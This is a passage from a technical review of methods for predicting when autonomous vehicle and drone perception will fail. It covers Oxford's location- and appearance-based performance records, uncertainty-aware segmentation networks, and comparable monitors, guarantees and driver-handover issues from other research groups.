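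The formula also assumes that the observations at a location are independent once θ is known, but the camera photographs the same person many times as the car approaches. Suppose each of the 10 observations at the bus stop came from a different pedestrian, and the software instead counted each pedestrian in ten successive images. The record would then show 80 successes in 100, and the probability that θ is at or below 0.5 would fall from 0.033 to less than one in a billion. The car would offer autonomy even if a wrong offer were 100 times as bad as a wrong denial, although the record contained no new information. Counting each pedestrian once per drive would avoid most of this error. Detections of two people on the same wet evening would still not be independent, but the appearance model would at least compare them with detections from other wet evenings.

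The laser labels are a further source of error. Gurău and colleagues checked them against hand labels for 3,627 pedestrians. They scored the support vector machine on each image against both sets of labels, and the two scores were strongly correlated. In some images, however, the detector scored well against the hand labels but badly against the laser labels, which means the laser had missed people the detector had found. The records would count those correct detections as failures. The team suspected that this was why MS-CNN, the stronger detector, appeared to make mistakes in more images than the support vector machine, but they did not repeat the check for MS-CNN.

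That kind of labelling error makes the car too cautious, but the opposite kind is more dangerous. If the laser and the camera both miss a pedestrian, perhaps one half hidden behind a parked van, the system records no error and the location looks as safe as before. Using a laser reduces this risk at night and in glare, but an obstruction can hide a person from both sensors.

An observation from three years ago also counts as much as one from yesterday, so if the council removes the bicycle rack, the location model will keep denying autonomy there until enough successes outweigh the old failures. The appearance model may recover sooner if images of the changed street no longer match the old ones. If the detector is replaced, the old counts describe the previous software, but an operator who had kept the images and laser data could run the new detector on them and rebuild the record.

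### Why not use the detector's own confidence?

Gurău and colleagues rejected the simpler design of offering autonomy whenever the detector was confident, mainly because confidence scores are often wrong in practice, especially for unfamiliar inputs and for detectors not designed to produce probabilities. They cited Grimmett and colleagues' work on introspective classifiers, and the road-sign results, which survived the corrigendum, support their reasoning. A performance record depends on whether the detector was right, so overconfidence does not affect it.

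They also argued that a detector's scores are hard to combine into a judgement about a whole image. The patches that the detector reports all have high scores, so a car that considers only those will tend to offer autonomy. If it also considers the low-scoring patches, most of which are false detections, it will tend to refuse. Raising the standard for offering autonomy would also amount to raising the detector's own threshold, so engineers could not adjust the two separately.

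This is a good reason not to use raw scores, but it does not show that records predict failure better. Gurău and colleagues said that a fair comparison would require changes to both methods, and they did not attempt one. There is little reason to choose between the two, since a record describes what usually happens at a location, while a confidence score describes the current image. If a child in an unusual costume appears at a location with a perfect record, the record gives no warning, but the detector's own uncertainty might. Gurău's doctoral thesis, *Predicting and improving perception performance for robotics applications*, treats records and confidence scores as two separate ways to predict failure.

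### Places with no record

On a new street, the flat curve gives a probability of τ that the detector is failing. If costs are equal, the car denies autonomy when τ is 0.6 and offers it when τ is 0.4, so the designer's settings alone determine the decision. Realistic costs make refusal the default, which is sensible, but people must then drive the car through each new place before it will offer autonomy there. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021), a survey, groups the methods of Hawke and Gurău together as ones that rely on returning to the same workspace.

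The two models differ when a familiar street changes. The location model would not respond to a first snowfall, and neither would the model of the localisation envelope. The appearance model would find few matching images, and with no observations to use, its estimate would return to the flat curve. With suitable costs, the car would then hand over to the driver. This protection depends on the localiser failing when the detector is likely to fail, which Gurău and colleagues assumed but did not test separately. The detector may still miss a cyclist in a dark coat on a street where the localiser matches the shopfronts perfectly.

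Vehicles with the same detector and similar cameras could share records, as Gorissen proposed for experiences, but one car would still have to visit each street first. A predictor that learns which kinds of scene cause trouble can at least give a warning on a street that no car in the fleet has seen. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Hecker, Dai and Van Gool, 2018) describes such a predictor, trained on camera images.

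## Recognising unfamiliar scenes with deep networks

On a street where its perception system has no performance record, a car can rely on little except that system's own confidence. Deep neural networks, which Grimmett and colleagues had not tested, now do most recognition work. This includes semantic segmentation, in which software labels every pixel of an image "road", "car", "sky" and so on. Like the older classifiers, such a network always assigns one of its labels, so if "horse" is not among them, it labels the pixels of a pony on a New Forest road as something else.

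Between 2021 and 2024 David Williams, working with Gadd, Daniele De Martini and Newman, trained networks that could reject such pixels instead.

### Why a deep network is so sure

A segmentation network calculates a score for each label, and a standard last step, the softmax, turns the scores into confidences:

confidence in a label = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all labels

If the scores for one pixel are 8 for sky, 2 for person and 1 for building, the confidence in "sky" is 99.7 per cent. Scores of −2, −8 and −9 give the same confidence, because the formula depends only on the gaps between the scores. A pixel that fits none of the labels well can therefore receive as much confidence as a perfect example of one.

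*Fool Me Once* (Williams, Gadd and colleagues, 2021) lists this among several causes of overconfidence. Another is the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding the network for pushing its confidence in the correct label closer to 1. In one example, a pedestrian stood closer to the camera than any in the training images, and an ordinary network labelled his shirt "sky" with high confidence.

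Averaging over many plausible models, as Grimmett and colleagues favoured, also works for deep networks within limits. In *Bayesian Optimization Meets Laplace Approximation for Robotic Introspection*, Humt, Lee and Triebel (2020) tested it on a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes. The network was right 93.3 per cent of the time, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Averaging the answers of 30 slightly altered copies cut the difference to 0.2 points and left the accuracy about the same. But the test photographs were of the same kind as the training ones, and each image needed 30 runs of the network.

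### Training on pasted photographs

The method in *Fool Me Once* gives the network examples of unfamiliar content. Williams and colleagues pasted patches from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, into street scenes, and pieces of street scenes into ImageNet photographs. They also pasted pieces of street scenes into street scenes, so that the network could not learn to treat every pasted edge as a sign of something unfamiliar. They blurred the joins and matched each patch's colour to the area it covered.

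The network summarises each small block of the image as a list of numbers, called a feature. Training compares the features in pairs. If a and b both come from street scenes, the loss for the pair is:

loss = −log [exp(a·b ÷ t) ÷ sum over all other features c of exp(a·c ÷ t)]

The product a·b is large when the two features are alike, and t is a constant. Training reduces the loss by moving street features closer together and pushing ImageNet features away from them. It does not pull the ImageNet features towards one another, because they come from photographs of unrelated things, such as teapots and giraffes. Some ImageNet photographs contain cars and people, so the software leaves out the fifth of the ImageNet features that are most similar to the street features.

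In a second stage, a small extra network learns to score how unfamiliar each pixel is. The car rejects pixels that score above a threshold, and the share of pixels it keeps is called the coverage.

The researchers measured accuracy by intersection over union (IoU). If 100 pixels show a pedestrian and the network marks 80 pixels as pedestrian, 60 of them correctly, the IoU is 60 ÷ (100 + 80 − 60), or 0.5. In the first test, the network had to find objects that the researchers had pasted into street scenes. Its IoU was 0.51, against 0.16 for an ordinary network that used its softmax confidence. Much of the gain came from careful blending. A simpler training objective scored 0.26 with plain pasting and 0.41 with blending.

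The second test used WildDash, a collection of real, unusual driving scenes from around the world. Most of the alternative methods did no better than the ordinary network, although they had all beaten it on the pasted objects, so success with artificial anomalies does not reliably predict success with real ones. The Oxford network's accuracy rose sharply when it rejected 40 per cent of pixels, while the other networks had to reject 70 to 80 per cent to do as well.

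The test favoured the new method somewhat, because Williams and colleagues chose the 1,000 WildDash images on which the ordinary network did worst. Any other network would tend to look better on those. Coverage of 60 per cent also means rejecting a large share of the pixels, and the average accuracy is the same whether they are in the sky or on the road ahead.

### Sense-Assess-eXplain

The group collected real unfamiliar scenes from its own driving in a project called Sense-Assess-eXplain (SAX), which the Lloyd's Register Foundation and the University of York funded through a programme on assuring autonomous systems. Gadd, De Martini and colleagues (2020) set out three aims in *Sense-Assess-eXplain (SAX)*. A vehicle should be able to sense its surroundings in severe weather, assess how well its own perception and navigation are working, and explain its decisions to people who are not engineers.

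They illustrated this with an imagined drive in which heavy rain worsens the vehicle's camera-based localisation, so it switches to radar and slows down. It tells the driver that it has slowed because of the rain and the slippery surface. It gives an engineer or auditor a more technical explanation, that a 5 per cent drop in localisation performance caused the switch.

The group collected data by driving a Jaguar Land Rover on highways, country lanes, mud paths and cobbled streets, in varied weather and light. The vehicle carried cameras, lasers, GPS, a spinning radar, and microphones in the wheel arches, since tyres sound different on gravel and wet tarmac. The team added satellite images and public weather records. Off the road, where trees can block GPS, they recorded the vehicle's true position with a surveyor's laser tracker that automatically follows a target.

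In 2020 the group had already released its radar drives through Oxford but was still collecting the SAX data. A labelled part of the SAX data appeared in *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (Williams, De Martini and colleagues, 2024). It has more than 700 images from London, the New Forest and the Scottish Highlands, with public labels for every pixel. The benchmark groups the images by place, so it measures the effect of unfamiliar surroundings better than the effect of rain or snow.

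A network trained only on Cityscapes, a set of mostly German street scenes, labelled 57 per cent of pixels correctly in London, 54 per cent in the New Forest and 39 per cent in Scotland. The three places are progressively less like the training data, and the Scottish scenes included lochs and gravel tracks.

### Learning doubt from unlabelled driving

Labelling images pixel by pixel is slow, but driving somewhere with a camera running is easy. The 2024 method, called γ-SSL, therefore learns from unlabelled images of the place where the robot will work. It assumes that if the network gives a pixel the same label in two altered versions of an image, the label is probably right. Training repeats four steps:

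1. Make two versions of an unlabelled image by cropping, enlarging and changing the colours.
2. Label both, and find the share of pixels whose labels agree.
3. Set a threshold, γ, so that the same share of pixels counts as certain.
4. Adjust the network to make the certain pixels agree better, and ignore the rest.

If 700 of 1,000 pixels agree, γ is set so that the 300 with the lowest scores count as uncertain. At first these may not be the 300 that disagreed. As the certain pixels become more consistent, they move away from the others, and the lowest-scoring pixels should come to be the ones that disagree.

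A pixel's score for each class is its similarity to that class's "prototype", the average feature of all the pixels labelled as that class. Suppose a patch of gravel has a similarity of 0.62 to road, 0.55 to terrain and 0.10 to car. An ordinary softmax, with the scaling Williams and colleagues used, would give "road" a confidence of 73 per cent. Their network adds γ as the score of an extra class, "none of these". If γ is 0.70, higher than all three similarities, "none of these" gets 70 per cent and the network rejects the pixel.

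The network can easily satisfy the training objective without learning anything useful by labelling everything "road", because every pair of images then agrees perfectly. To prevent this, the researchers added terms that keep features and prototypes spread out, and labelled the two versions of each image in different ways. When they removed the second safeguard, the network nearly always collapsed in this way.

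### What the car keeps and what it gives up

Williams and colleagues summarised the results with a score that penalises confident mistakes most:

F0.5 = 1.25 × a ÷ (1.25 × a + b + 0.25 × c)

Here a is the share of all pixels that the network labelled correctly and accepted, b is the share it labelled wrongly but accepted, and c is the share it labelled correctly but rejected. An accepted mistake counts four times as much as a needless rejection because, they reasoned, accepted mistakes cause accidents, while needless rejections only make a robot overcautious.

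The published scores are enough to calculate the trade-off in each place. The table uses the threshold that gave the best F0.5.

| Place | Correct if the car accepts every pixel | Share of pixels accepted | Correct among accepted pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 70% | 59% | 93% |
| New Forest | 60% | 45% | 91% |
| Scotland | 43% | 33% | 72% |

In London the car rejected about two-fifths of the pixels in the image, and its error rate on the rest fell from 30 to 7 per cent. In Scotland it rejected two-thirds, and more than a quarter of the remaining pixels were still misclassified. Training first on unlabelled London images and then on Scottish ones raised the share of all pixels that were both accepted and correct from 24 to 37 per cent, with more than 80 per cent of the accepted pixels correct.

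Nobody can know the best threshold before driving somewhere new, but the γ obtained from training worked almost as well as one tuned on 20 labelled images. Using a threshold suited to one of the three places in the other two lowered the F0.5 score by less than 0.2 per cent.

To compare methods without fixing a threshold, the researchers used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct pixel gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. In London, γ-SSL scored 0.895. The best competing method, which ran one network eight times with random parts switched off, scored 0.755. Ten separately trained networks scored 0.60 when the researchers used the entropy of their average prediction, while a single network's softmax confidence scored 0.72. Averaging over models therefore did not always give better uncertainty estimates. Across all the averaging methods, a related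 measure of performance fell by 18 per cent between the New Forest and Scotland.

The paper's explanation relies on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model, shrinks with more training data, and can be measured by averaging over models. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the data. According to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), unfamiliar objects normally call for measuring epistemic uncertainty. Williams and colleagues argued that a network whose fixed list of labels doesn't include horses can never label one correctly, however its weights change. They therefore classed this kind of error as aleatoric and argued that the network can learn to recognise it directly from images.

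Their results are good evidence that the direct approach works, but its advantage shrank when the labelled training data improved. When a larger and more varied set of American street scenes replaced Cityscapes, the average of ten networks scored 0.866 in Scotland, slightly ahead of the best γ-SSL model at 0.855.

AUROC can also be misleading. One of the collapsed networks had learned to place almost everything near "road", yet it scored 0.851 in London, higher than any rival method.

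When the researchers ran the same training on Cityscapes images instead of the unlabelled local ones, the score in London fell from 0.895 to 0.793. This resembles what Hawke and colleagues found with pedestrian detectors, although here the team did not have to check any detections. Some of the benefit also carried over to WildDash, where a model trained on the London and Scottish images scored 0.852, against 0.803 for the best rival.

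On a powerful graphics processor, γ-SSL processed 183 images a second, about as many as an ordinary network, while the ten-network ensemble processed between 3 and 17, depending on memory.

### Hiding half the image

*Masked γ-SSL* (Williams, Gadd and colleagues, 2024) replaced the cropping and recolouring with a simpler test. A fixed network, already trained to label street scenes, labels the whole image. A second network labels the same image with a random half of its patches hidden. If the scene is familiar, the second network can infer the hidden parts from the visible ones, and the two sets of labels agree. As before, the software sets γ from the share of labels that agree. It rejects a pixel when the second network's highest softmax confidence for that pixel is below γ.

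Hiding patches independently matters because street scenes contain objects of very different sizes. A large mask can completely cover a distant traffic light, which then could not be inferred from the rest of the picture. The method was also less sensitive to its settings than cropping and recolouring were.

Both networks started from DINOv2, a general image network already trained on a very large collection of unlabelled photographs. The table gives each method's best F0.5, with the share of all pixels that were both accepted and correct.

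| Method | Pretrained on general photographs | London | New Forest | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network run eight times with parts switched off | No | 0.816 (54%) | 0.825 (52%) | 0.687 (22%) |
| γ-SSL, trained on local images | No | 0.893 (55%) | 0.885 (53%) | 0.826 (37%) |
| DINOv2, left unchanged, with softmax confidence | Yes | 0.899 (66%) | 0.916 (64%) | 0.857 (51%) |
| Five DINOv2 networks averaged | Yes | 0.939 (70%) | 0.940 (70%) | 0.894 (55%) |
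| Masked γ-SSL, trained on local images | Yes | 0.948 (69%) | 0.948 (70%) | 0.905 (57%) |

In the third row, DINOv2 with a standard segmentation stage on top, trained on Cityscapes labels alone, did better in Scotland than γ-SSL, which had trained on Scottish images. Pretraining probably explains much of the gap, though perhaps not all of it, because the two also differ in design. Masked training does better still, but is only about 0.01 ahead of five averaged networks. Its greater advantage over them is that it needs one run per image instead of five.

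Letting DINOv2 adapt to the labelled street scenes raised its F0.5 on Cityscapes from 0.933 to 0.944 but lowered it in Scotland from 0.857 to 0.805. An engineer who tested only on Cityscapes would have chosen the version that was worse at recognising its mistakes in Scotland.

### Since 2024

Masked γ-SSL appears to be the group's latest paper on segmentation uncertainty, as of October 2026. Others have continued to work on the problem, using some of the same methods. In *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025) train on artificial unfamiliar objects, as *Fool Me Once* did. They report that segmentation models still misclassify unknown objects with confidence, and that existing detectors confuse rare known objects with unknown ones. Their method represents the uncertainty from rare examples and from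 flaws in the artificial ones.

Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026) describe *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* as the first systematic evaluation of uncertainty methods on a segmentation foundation model, a large general model pretrained on varied data. Two years earlier, the Oxford group compared averaging, dropout and softmax confidence on DINOv2, which is a general image encoder and not a segmentation model. Landgraf and colleagues found that accuracy, reliability and speed still trade off against one another, so larger models have not removed the choice that the Oxford group faced.

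The newer methods are hard to rank against Masked γ-SSL. Hölle and colleagues show results on Segment-Me-If-You-Can and Lost and Found, two collections where the task is to find unexpected objects. In the SAX test, a method must catch unexpected objects, such as a horse, and also familiar ones that the network mislabels, such as a hedge labelled "terrain". A method could do very well at one task and poorly at the other.

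*Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) is closer to what a car needs, because it detects unfamiliar objects on the road and requires no extra training. It uses a foundation model's confidence that each pixel is road. Even with a robust model, low confidence alone produced false alarms on textured road surfaces and at the boundaries between surface types, so the method also estimates depth from the same single image and suppresses the alarm where the estimated surface is smooth.

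## Knowing when sensing fails as an account of robot safety

The Oxford methods for predicting failure work from different data, but the same argument about safety lies behind them:

1. Nobody can fully verify a learned perception system before it goes into use.
2. Software can predict many of the system's failures from the place, the appearance of the scene or the system's own uncertainty.
3. When the software predicts a failure, the vehicle has something safer to fall back on.
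4. A vehicle should therefore act alone only where it has reason to trust its senses.

The opening pages of Gurău and colleagues' 2017 article come closest to stating the whole argument. The evidence that failures are predictable comes from across the group. Hawke and colleagues traced a detector's false alarms to particular streets and seasons. Churchill, Dequaire and their colleagues predicted localisation failures from position and appearance, and Grimmett, Williams and their colleagues looked for classifiers that are uncertain when they are wrong. As a fallback, the RobotCar could return control to its driver or slow to a stop, and the imagined car in the SAX project switched from camera to radar and slowed down.

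The argument also assumes that a car that perceives well will drive safely. In Gurău and colleagues' decision model, a robot whose detector is performing well "presents no risk" when it drives itself. But a planner with perfect information can still pull out into a gap that is too small, so the argument covers only accidents caused by perception failures.

### Why testing beforehand is not enough

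Formally verifying a system means proving that its output will meet a specification for every input it may receive. Gurău and colleagues called this impossible for robots that learn from data. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, gave two reasons. Most verification methods do not scale to neural networks as large as those that robots use, and nobody can list in advance all the conditions a robot will face outdoors. Ordinary testing can miss these conditions too, because engineers usually draw the training and test images from the same collection. Rahman and colleagues therefore favoured run-time monitoring, which means checking a system's performance while it works, without anyone supplying the right answers.

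An operator can reduce the gap by restricting the task. A shuttle that runs on one private road in daylight meets few surprises, and engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a car that goes anywhere. Even on a fixed route, though, the weather and the people who use the road vary.

A more awkward objection is that most monitors are learned systems too, so a network that predicts a pedestrian detector's mistakes is no easier to verify than the detector. Rabiee and Biswas, of the University of Texas at Austin, offered a partial reply in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, arguing that predicting errors is simpler than perception itself, so a much smaller network can do it.

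An imperfect monitor can still help if it fails on different occasions from the detector. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and a monitor gives a warning in nine out of ten of those cases. Together they miss one in 10,000. But if the detector's worst misses happen in fog, and neither system was exposed to fog in training, the monitor adds little in those conditions.

### Monitors with the same blind spots

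A classifier's own uncertainty estimate is the most vulnerable to this problem, because the same network produces it and the label from the same image. In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University objected to such measures. They also pointed out that engineers have to redesign them for each system, and that the robot must run its whole vision system before it can detect that the output is unreliable.

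Their own monitor used only the raw images. A small drone flew through a forest with one forward-facing camera, and its software used the images to estimate depth and choose among 78 possible paths, each 5 metres long. On data-collection flights, a stereo camera also measured depth. The researchers scored each image by the share of paths that the single-camera system correctly judged clear or blocked, then trained a network to predict that score from the image and the apparent motion between frames. They trained it on 50,000 images and checked it on 10,000.

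If a monitor works, discarding the images it rates worst should reduce the average depth error on the rest. Daftry and colleagues found that their monitor reduced this error more than discarding images by the vision system's own uncertainty, measured as the average variance of its depth estimates. With the least accurate of three depth systems, using that uncertainty did little better than chance. They compared the monitor with only one simple measure of uncertainty, and they expected a combination of the two approaches to work better than either alone.

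The monitor and the vision system still share a camera. The monitor can recognise glare without detecting what the glare hides, but the shared camera is a greater problem with something like a thin wire, which may leave no trace in the image for either system to detect.

Rabiee and Biswas used disagreement between sensors to train their monitor. If a lidar and a stereo camera give different distances to a wall, the software records a camera error and learns what the image looked like. Only a few vehicles in a fleet would need the expensive lidar. A robot can also check an early estimate against a later one made from closer up. The laser labels in the Milton Keynes experiment worked on the same principle, but the Texas method learns what kind of scene causes errors, so it can give warnings in places no robot has visited.

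Rabiee and Biswas conceded that their monitor, like any learned model, makes mistakes on inputs unlike its training data. They argued that robots can easily collect this data wherever they work, without human labels, so unfamiliar inputs become rare. That is a good answer for a fleet that has been in service for a year, but it does not help on the first night of snow, because the monitor can learn from snow only after a robot has driven through it. Engineers must also retrain or adjust the monitor whenever they change the perception system, because the system's errors change too.

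Other monitors check the output for contradictions and need no examples of failure. Rahman and colleagues describe one by Ramanagopal and others that compares the objects detected in the two images of a stereo pair and tracks them over time. If a car appears in only one image, or vanishes between frames, the detector has probably missed it. Like the Oxford localiser's lost test, this check cannot detect an error that all the images share.

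### Learned warnings against failure counts

Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, tested how well learned warnings carry over to new places. They compared their system with one that counts how often the robot has failed on each stretch of a route and plans around the worst stretches. These counts resemble Oxford's location model, but they cover failures of the whole robot, not only of its pedestrian detector.

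The researchers trained their system in one set of environments and tested it in others. They used a simulated car in a city and a real four-wheeled robot indoors, where blank walls and reflective surfaces caused errors in its stereo camera's readings.

| Test | Tasks | Completed with learned warnings | Completed with failure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot in a maze | 11 | 100% | 73% |
| Real robot on a whole floor of a building | 20 | 100% | 80% |
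| Simulated city | 100 | 97% | 83% |

A robot that relies on counts has to fail at a place before it can avoid that place, and some of those failures were collisions. In the simulated city, the learned system avoided 14 of about 15 catastrophic failures, while the count-based system avoided nine. But the tests covered only the robots' early experience of each place. Counts should improve with repeated visits, and Gurău and colleagues designed their records for vehicles that drive the same streets for months.

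In the unfamiliar simulated city, the learned warning system correctly identified catastrophic and recoverable failures each a little over 70 per cent of the time. Most of its errors came when the cause of the failure looked very different from the training examples.

Rabiee and colleagues' design limits the damage by learning from actual failures as well. After each trip along a stretch, it updates the odds that the robot will fail there:

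new odds = old odds × (odds given by the latest evidence ÷ odds assumed at the start)

Suppose the system starts by assuming a 1 per cent chance of failure. If the camera-based predictor gives 30 per cent on the first trip, the estimate becomes 30 per cent. If the predictor gives 30 per cent again on the second trip, the estimate rises to 95 per cent, because the formula treats the two warnings as independent evidence even though the same blank wall may have caused both. Oxford's performance records have a similar weakness when they count one pedestrian several times.

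### How far a guarantee reaches

None of these monitors comes with a limit on how often it will miss a failure. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, set out to provide one at Princeton University. They used PAC-Bayes theory, which limits a learned model's error on new cases by adding a margin to its error on the training cases:

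error in new environments ≤ error in training environments + √[(D + ln(2√N ÷ δ)) ÷ 2N]

N is the number of training environments, and D measures how far training has moved the monitor from its starting point. δ is the chance, which the designer accepts, that an unrepresentative training set makes the limit false. If D is zero and δ is 0.01, the margin is about 2 percentage points with 10,000 training environments and nearly 20 with 100. (Strictly, the formula applies to a family of similar networks, from which the robot picks one at random.)

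The researchers tested the method on a small drone that steered around obstacles using depth images. If the monitor predicted a collision, the drone stopped and landed. The researchers used 10,000 simulated layouts to choose a starting point for the monitor and another 10,000 to train it and calculate the limit. One setting had randomly placed obstacles, and the other had some obstacles directly behind others, out of the camera's view.

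| Measure | Random obstacles | Hidden obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated flights that crash without the monitor | 25.3% | 51.4% |
| Guaranteed limit on the monitor's errors | 12.8% | 15.4% |
| Monitor's errors in simulation | 10.1% | 12.5% |
| Monitor's errors in 15 real flights | 1 | 2 |

All three errors in the real flights were false alarms. Whenever the monitor stopped the drone, Farid and colleagues flew the same course again without the monitor to see whether the drone would have crashed. The drone would have crashed on 11 flights, and the monitor had stopped it in time on all of them. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A monitor that missed one crash in five would still catch all 11 nearly 9 per cent of the time.

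A limit on total errors can be misleading when failures are rare. Farid and colleagues gave a simple example in which 12.5 per cent of runs fail. The predictor with the fewest total errors never gives a warning, so it is right 87.5 per cent of the time but misses every failure. They therefore derived separate limits for missed failures and false alarms, so that a designer can give more weight to missed failures. Separate limits are essential for a road vehicle, which should fail far less often than in this example.

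They also compared their approach with conformal prediction, another way to obtain error limits, which needs less data. Its usual guarantee holds on average over all the training sets an engineer might have collected. In a simulation with an error limit of 5 per cent, the average error stayed within the limit but many individual predictors exceeded it, so an operator who trains one monitor cannot assume that it will stay within the limit.

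The Princeton guarantee holds only if new environments come from the same source as the training ones. The drone's courses were new, but the same procedure produced them all, and the guarantee does not cover a change like the first snowfall. The test also left out sensor failure. A motion-capture system measured where the obstacles were, and software generated the depth images from those measurements, so the drone never encountered glare, darkness or a dirty lens. It crashed because of what it could not see or how it steered. The method could in principle handle poor images, but it would need thousands of examples of them.

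### Unfamiliar scenes and unsafe ones

A monitor that reacts to unfamiliar inputs may stop a vehicle unnecessarily. Farid and colleagues noted that an environment can be extremely unlikely and still harmless. In the forest tests, Daftry and colleagues' monitor flagged open ground, which was not in its training data. They counted this among its successes, and a single camera may indeed measure depth badly over plain grass, but a clearing is one of the safest places for a drone that has to avoid trees.

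Errors on familiar inputs are just as important. The detector in Milton Keynes kept being fooled by a bicycle rack, which was a familiar object. In *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) distinguish novelty rejection, which refuses inputs far from the training data, from ambiguity rejection, which refuses inputs close to the boundary between two classes. They found only a few attempts to combine the two.

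The best reply is to predict failure itself, as the performance records and the Carnegie Mellon monitor do. But such a monitor has to learn from failures, and there are none yet from a new kind of scene. Novelty is then the only warning available, and it may be worth accepting false alarms. Rahman and colleagues report one experiment, by Richter and Roy, in which a robot switched to cautious behaviour whenever the camera image looked unlike its training data. The robot had fewer collisions than the baseline and finished its routes faster.

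### The time a driver needs

The consequences of a false alarm depend on the fallback. For a car with a person at the wheel, the usual fallback is to return control to the driver. Gurău and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Merat, Jamson and others, which found that a driver can need up to 15 seconds to resume control and up to 40 seconds to stabilise it. The table shows how far a car would travel in the 15 and 40 seconds after the warning.

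| Speed | In 15 seconds | In 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 miles an hour | 130 metres | 360 metres |
| 30 miles an hour | 200 metres | 540 metres |
| 70 miles an hour | 470 metres | 1,250 metres |

A warning based on the live image arrives when the vehicle has reached the difficult place or is at most a few seconds away. That is too late for an inattentive driver to take over, so most of the monitors described above cannot be used to call on one. Gurău and colleagues drew the same conclusion and stressed that their location model can mark the difficult sections before the journey begins.

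But this choice gives up some accuracy, because in their own results the appearance model, which needs the live image, predicted the detector's mistakes better. One compromise would be to plan the journey with records from similar hours and weather, much as Gadd and Newman chose which parts of a map to send to each car. Nobody at Oxford tested this for detectors.

A late warning can still be enough for a fallback that needs no driver. The Princeton drone took half a second to stop, so its monitor had to predict a collision only ten images ahead. When Daftry and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm, the drone flew sideways or up and down for three seconds without turning, because rotation and bad exposure were known to confuse its camera. Rabiee and colleagues' robot chose a different route. A car at 30 miles an hour can brake gently to a halt in about 30 metres, but stopping this way is reasonable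 on a quiet street and dangerous in the middle lane of a motorway. The third premise therefore holds only in some places, and a car would need to determine where it can safely stop as well as where it can see.

The driver can also make mistakes. Gurău and colleagues assumed that a human operator would "perform the task reliably", so their model includes no penalty for handing over control when the detector is failing. Suppose that at one junction the car would make a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 passes, and a driver who has just looked up from a phone would make one in 500. Handing over to this driver would double the risk, even if the car's record there is poor. Handing over to an alert driver who makes one such mistake in 10,000 passes would cut the risk by 90%.

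Ruggieri and Pugnana describe learning to defer, a branch of machine learning whose methods account for the human's errors and the cost of asking, and limit how many cases go to the human. To use these methods on the road, researchers would need records of how drivers perform in the seconds after a takeover, collected in many kinds of place.

### Setting the cost of a mistake

In the Oxford model, whether the car offers autonomy depends on how much worse a wrong offer is judged to be than a wrong refusal. Gurău and colleagues wrote that this ratio "ultimately comes down to a choice that the system designer has to make". The decision to rely on the car's sensors therefore depends partly on the designer's judgment. A needless refusal inconveniences the driver, while a wrong offer may injure a pedestrian who had no say in the decision.

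In the method's defence, every self-driving car makes this trade-off, often through thresholds that nobody outside the company could interpret. A regulator or a court can inspect and dispute a stated ratio. Too much caution is also a problem. Gurău and colleagues observed that both kinds of mistake reduce the user's trust, and a driver may stop using a system that keeps handing back control.

Designers can avoid the ratio by setting a limit on errors. In one version of the problem that Ruggieri and Pugnana describe, the designer chooses the highest acceptable error rate among accepted cases, and the software accepts as many cases as it can within that limit. People can compare an error rate with the record of human drivers. Judged by error rate, the Oxford detectors were far from good enough. They made so many mistakes in Milton Keynes that a limit of 1 per cent might have left the car offering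 autonomy almost nowhere.

### What the experiments counted

The Oxford experiments counted perception errors, whether or not those errors would have mattered for driving, and none measured crashes. They therefore cannot show how much safer a vehicle becomes when it refuses to drive in certain places.

The other groups came closer. Daftry and colleagues measured how far the drone flew before its pilot had to step in to prevent a crash. With the monitor and its emergency manoeuvres, the drone averaged more than 1,000 metres, or about 11 minutes at 1.5 metres a second, which was considerably further than without them, especially where the trees were dense. Farid and colleagues counted collisions, and Rabiee and colleagues counted tasks the robot failed to complete.

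All three studies used settings in which the robot failed often, so a few dozen flights or a hundred tasks were enough to show a difference. Collisions on public roads are far rarer, and a trial would need vastly more driving than the 60 kilometres at Milton Keynes to detect a change in their number. A more practical step would be to replay recorded drives and count only the pedestrians the detector missed within the car's path and stopping distance. If those misses were concentrated where the monitor had refused autonomy, the Oxford argument would be much stronger.

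### What later researchers took from the Oxford work

Other roboticists have generally treated the Oxford papers as early examples of run-time monitoring and then tried to remove their restrictions. Rahman and colleagues group the monitors of 2021 by whether they rely on past experience, contradictions in the output or uncertainty, and they place Oxford papers in the past-experience and uncertainty groups. They call the work of Grimmett and colleagues one of the earlier attempts to monitor robot perception through uncertainty. They also repeat its advice to use several models for critical decisions, without the qualification that the corrigendum added. Daftry and colleagues credit the same work with showing the value of assessing accuracy realistically, before objecting to confidence taken from a system's output.

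The Texas researchers are more critical of Gurău and colleagues. Rabiee and Biswas say that the method only classifies outcomes as success or failure, and that it needs enough labelled failures before the robot enters service. The first point is fair, but the second matters less than it seems, because the laser supplies the labels without human effort. Rabiee and colleagues call the method reactive because it chooses a level of autonomy at each moment, but that description fits only the appearance model.

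The survey by Rahman and colleagues ended by calling for monitors that consider the whole robot and the interaction between its parts, not just one perception module. By 2025 the general theory had advanced on several of the separate decisions involved, but Ruggieri and Pugnana knew of no effective way to learn a system that can both choose among several models and decline to answer. A car in heavy rain needs both abilities to decide whether to rely on its camera, switch to radar or stop driving autonomously.
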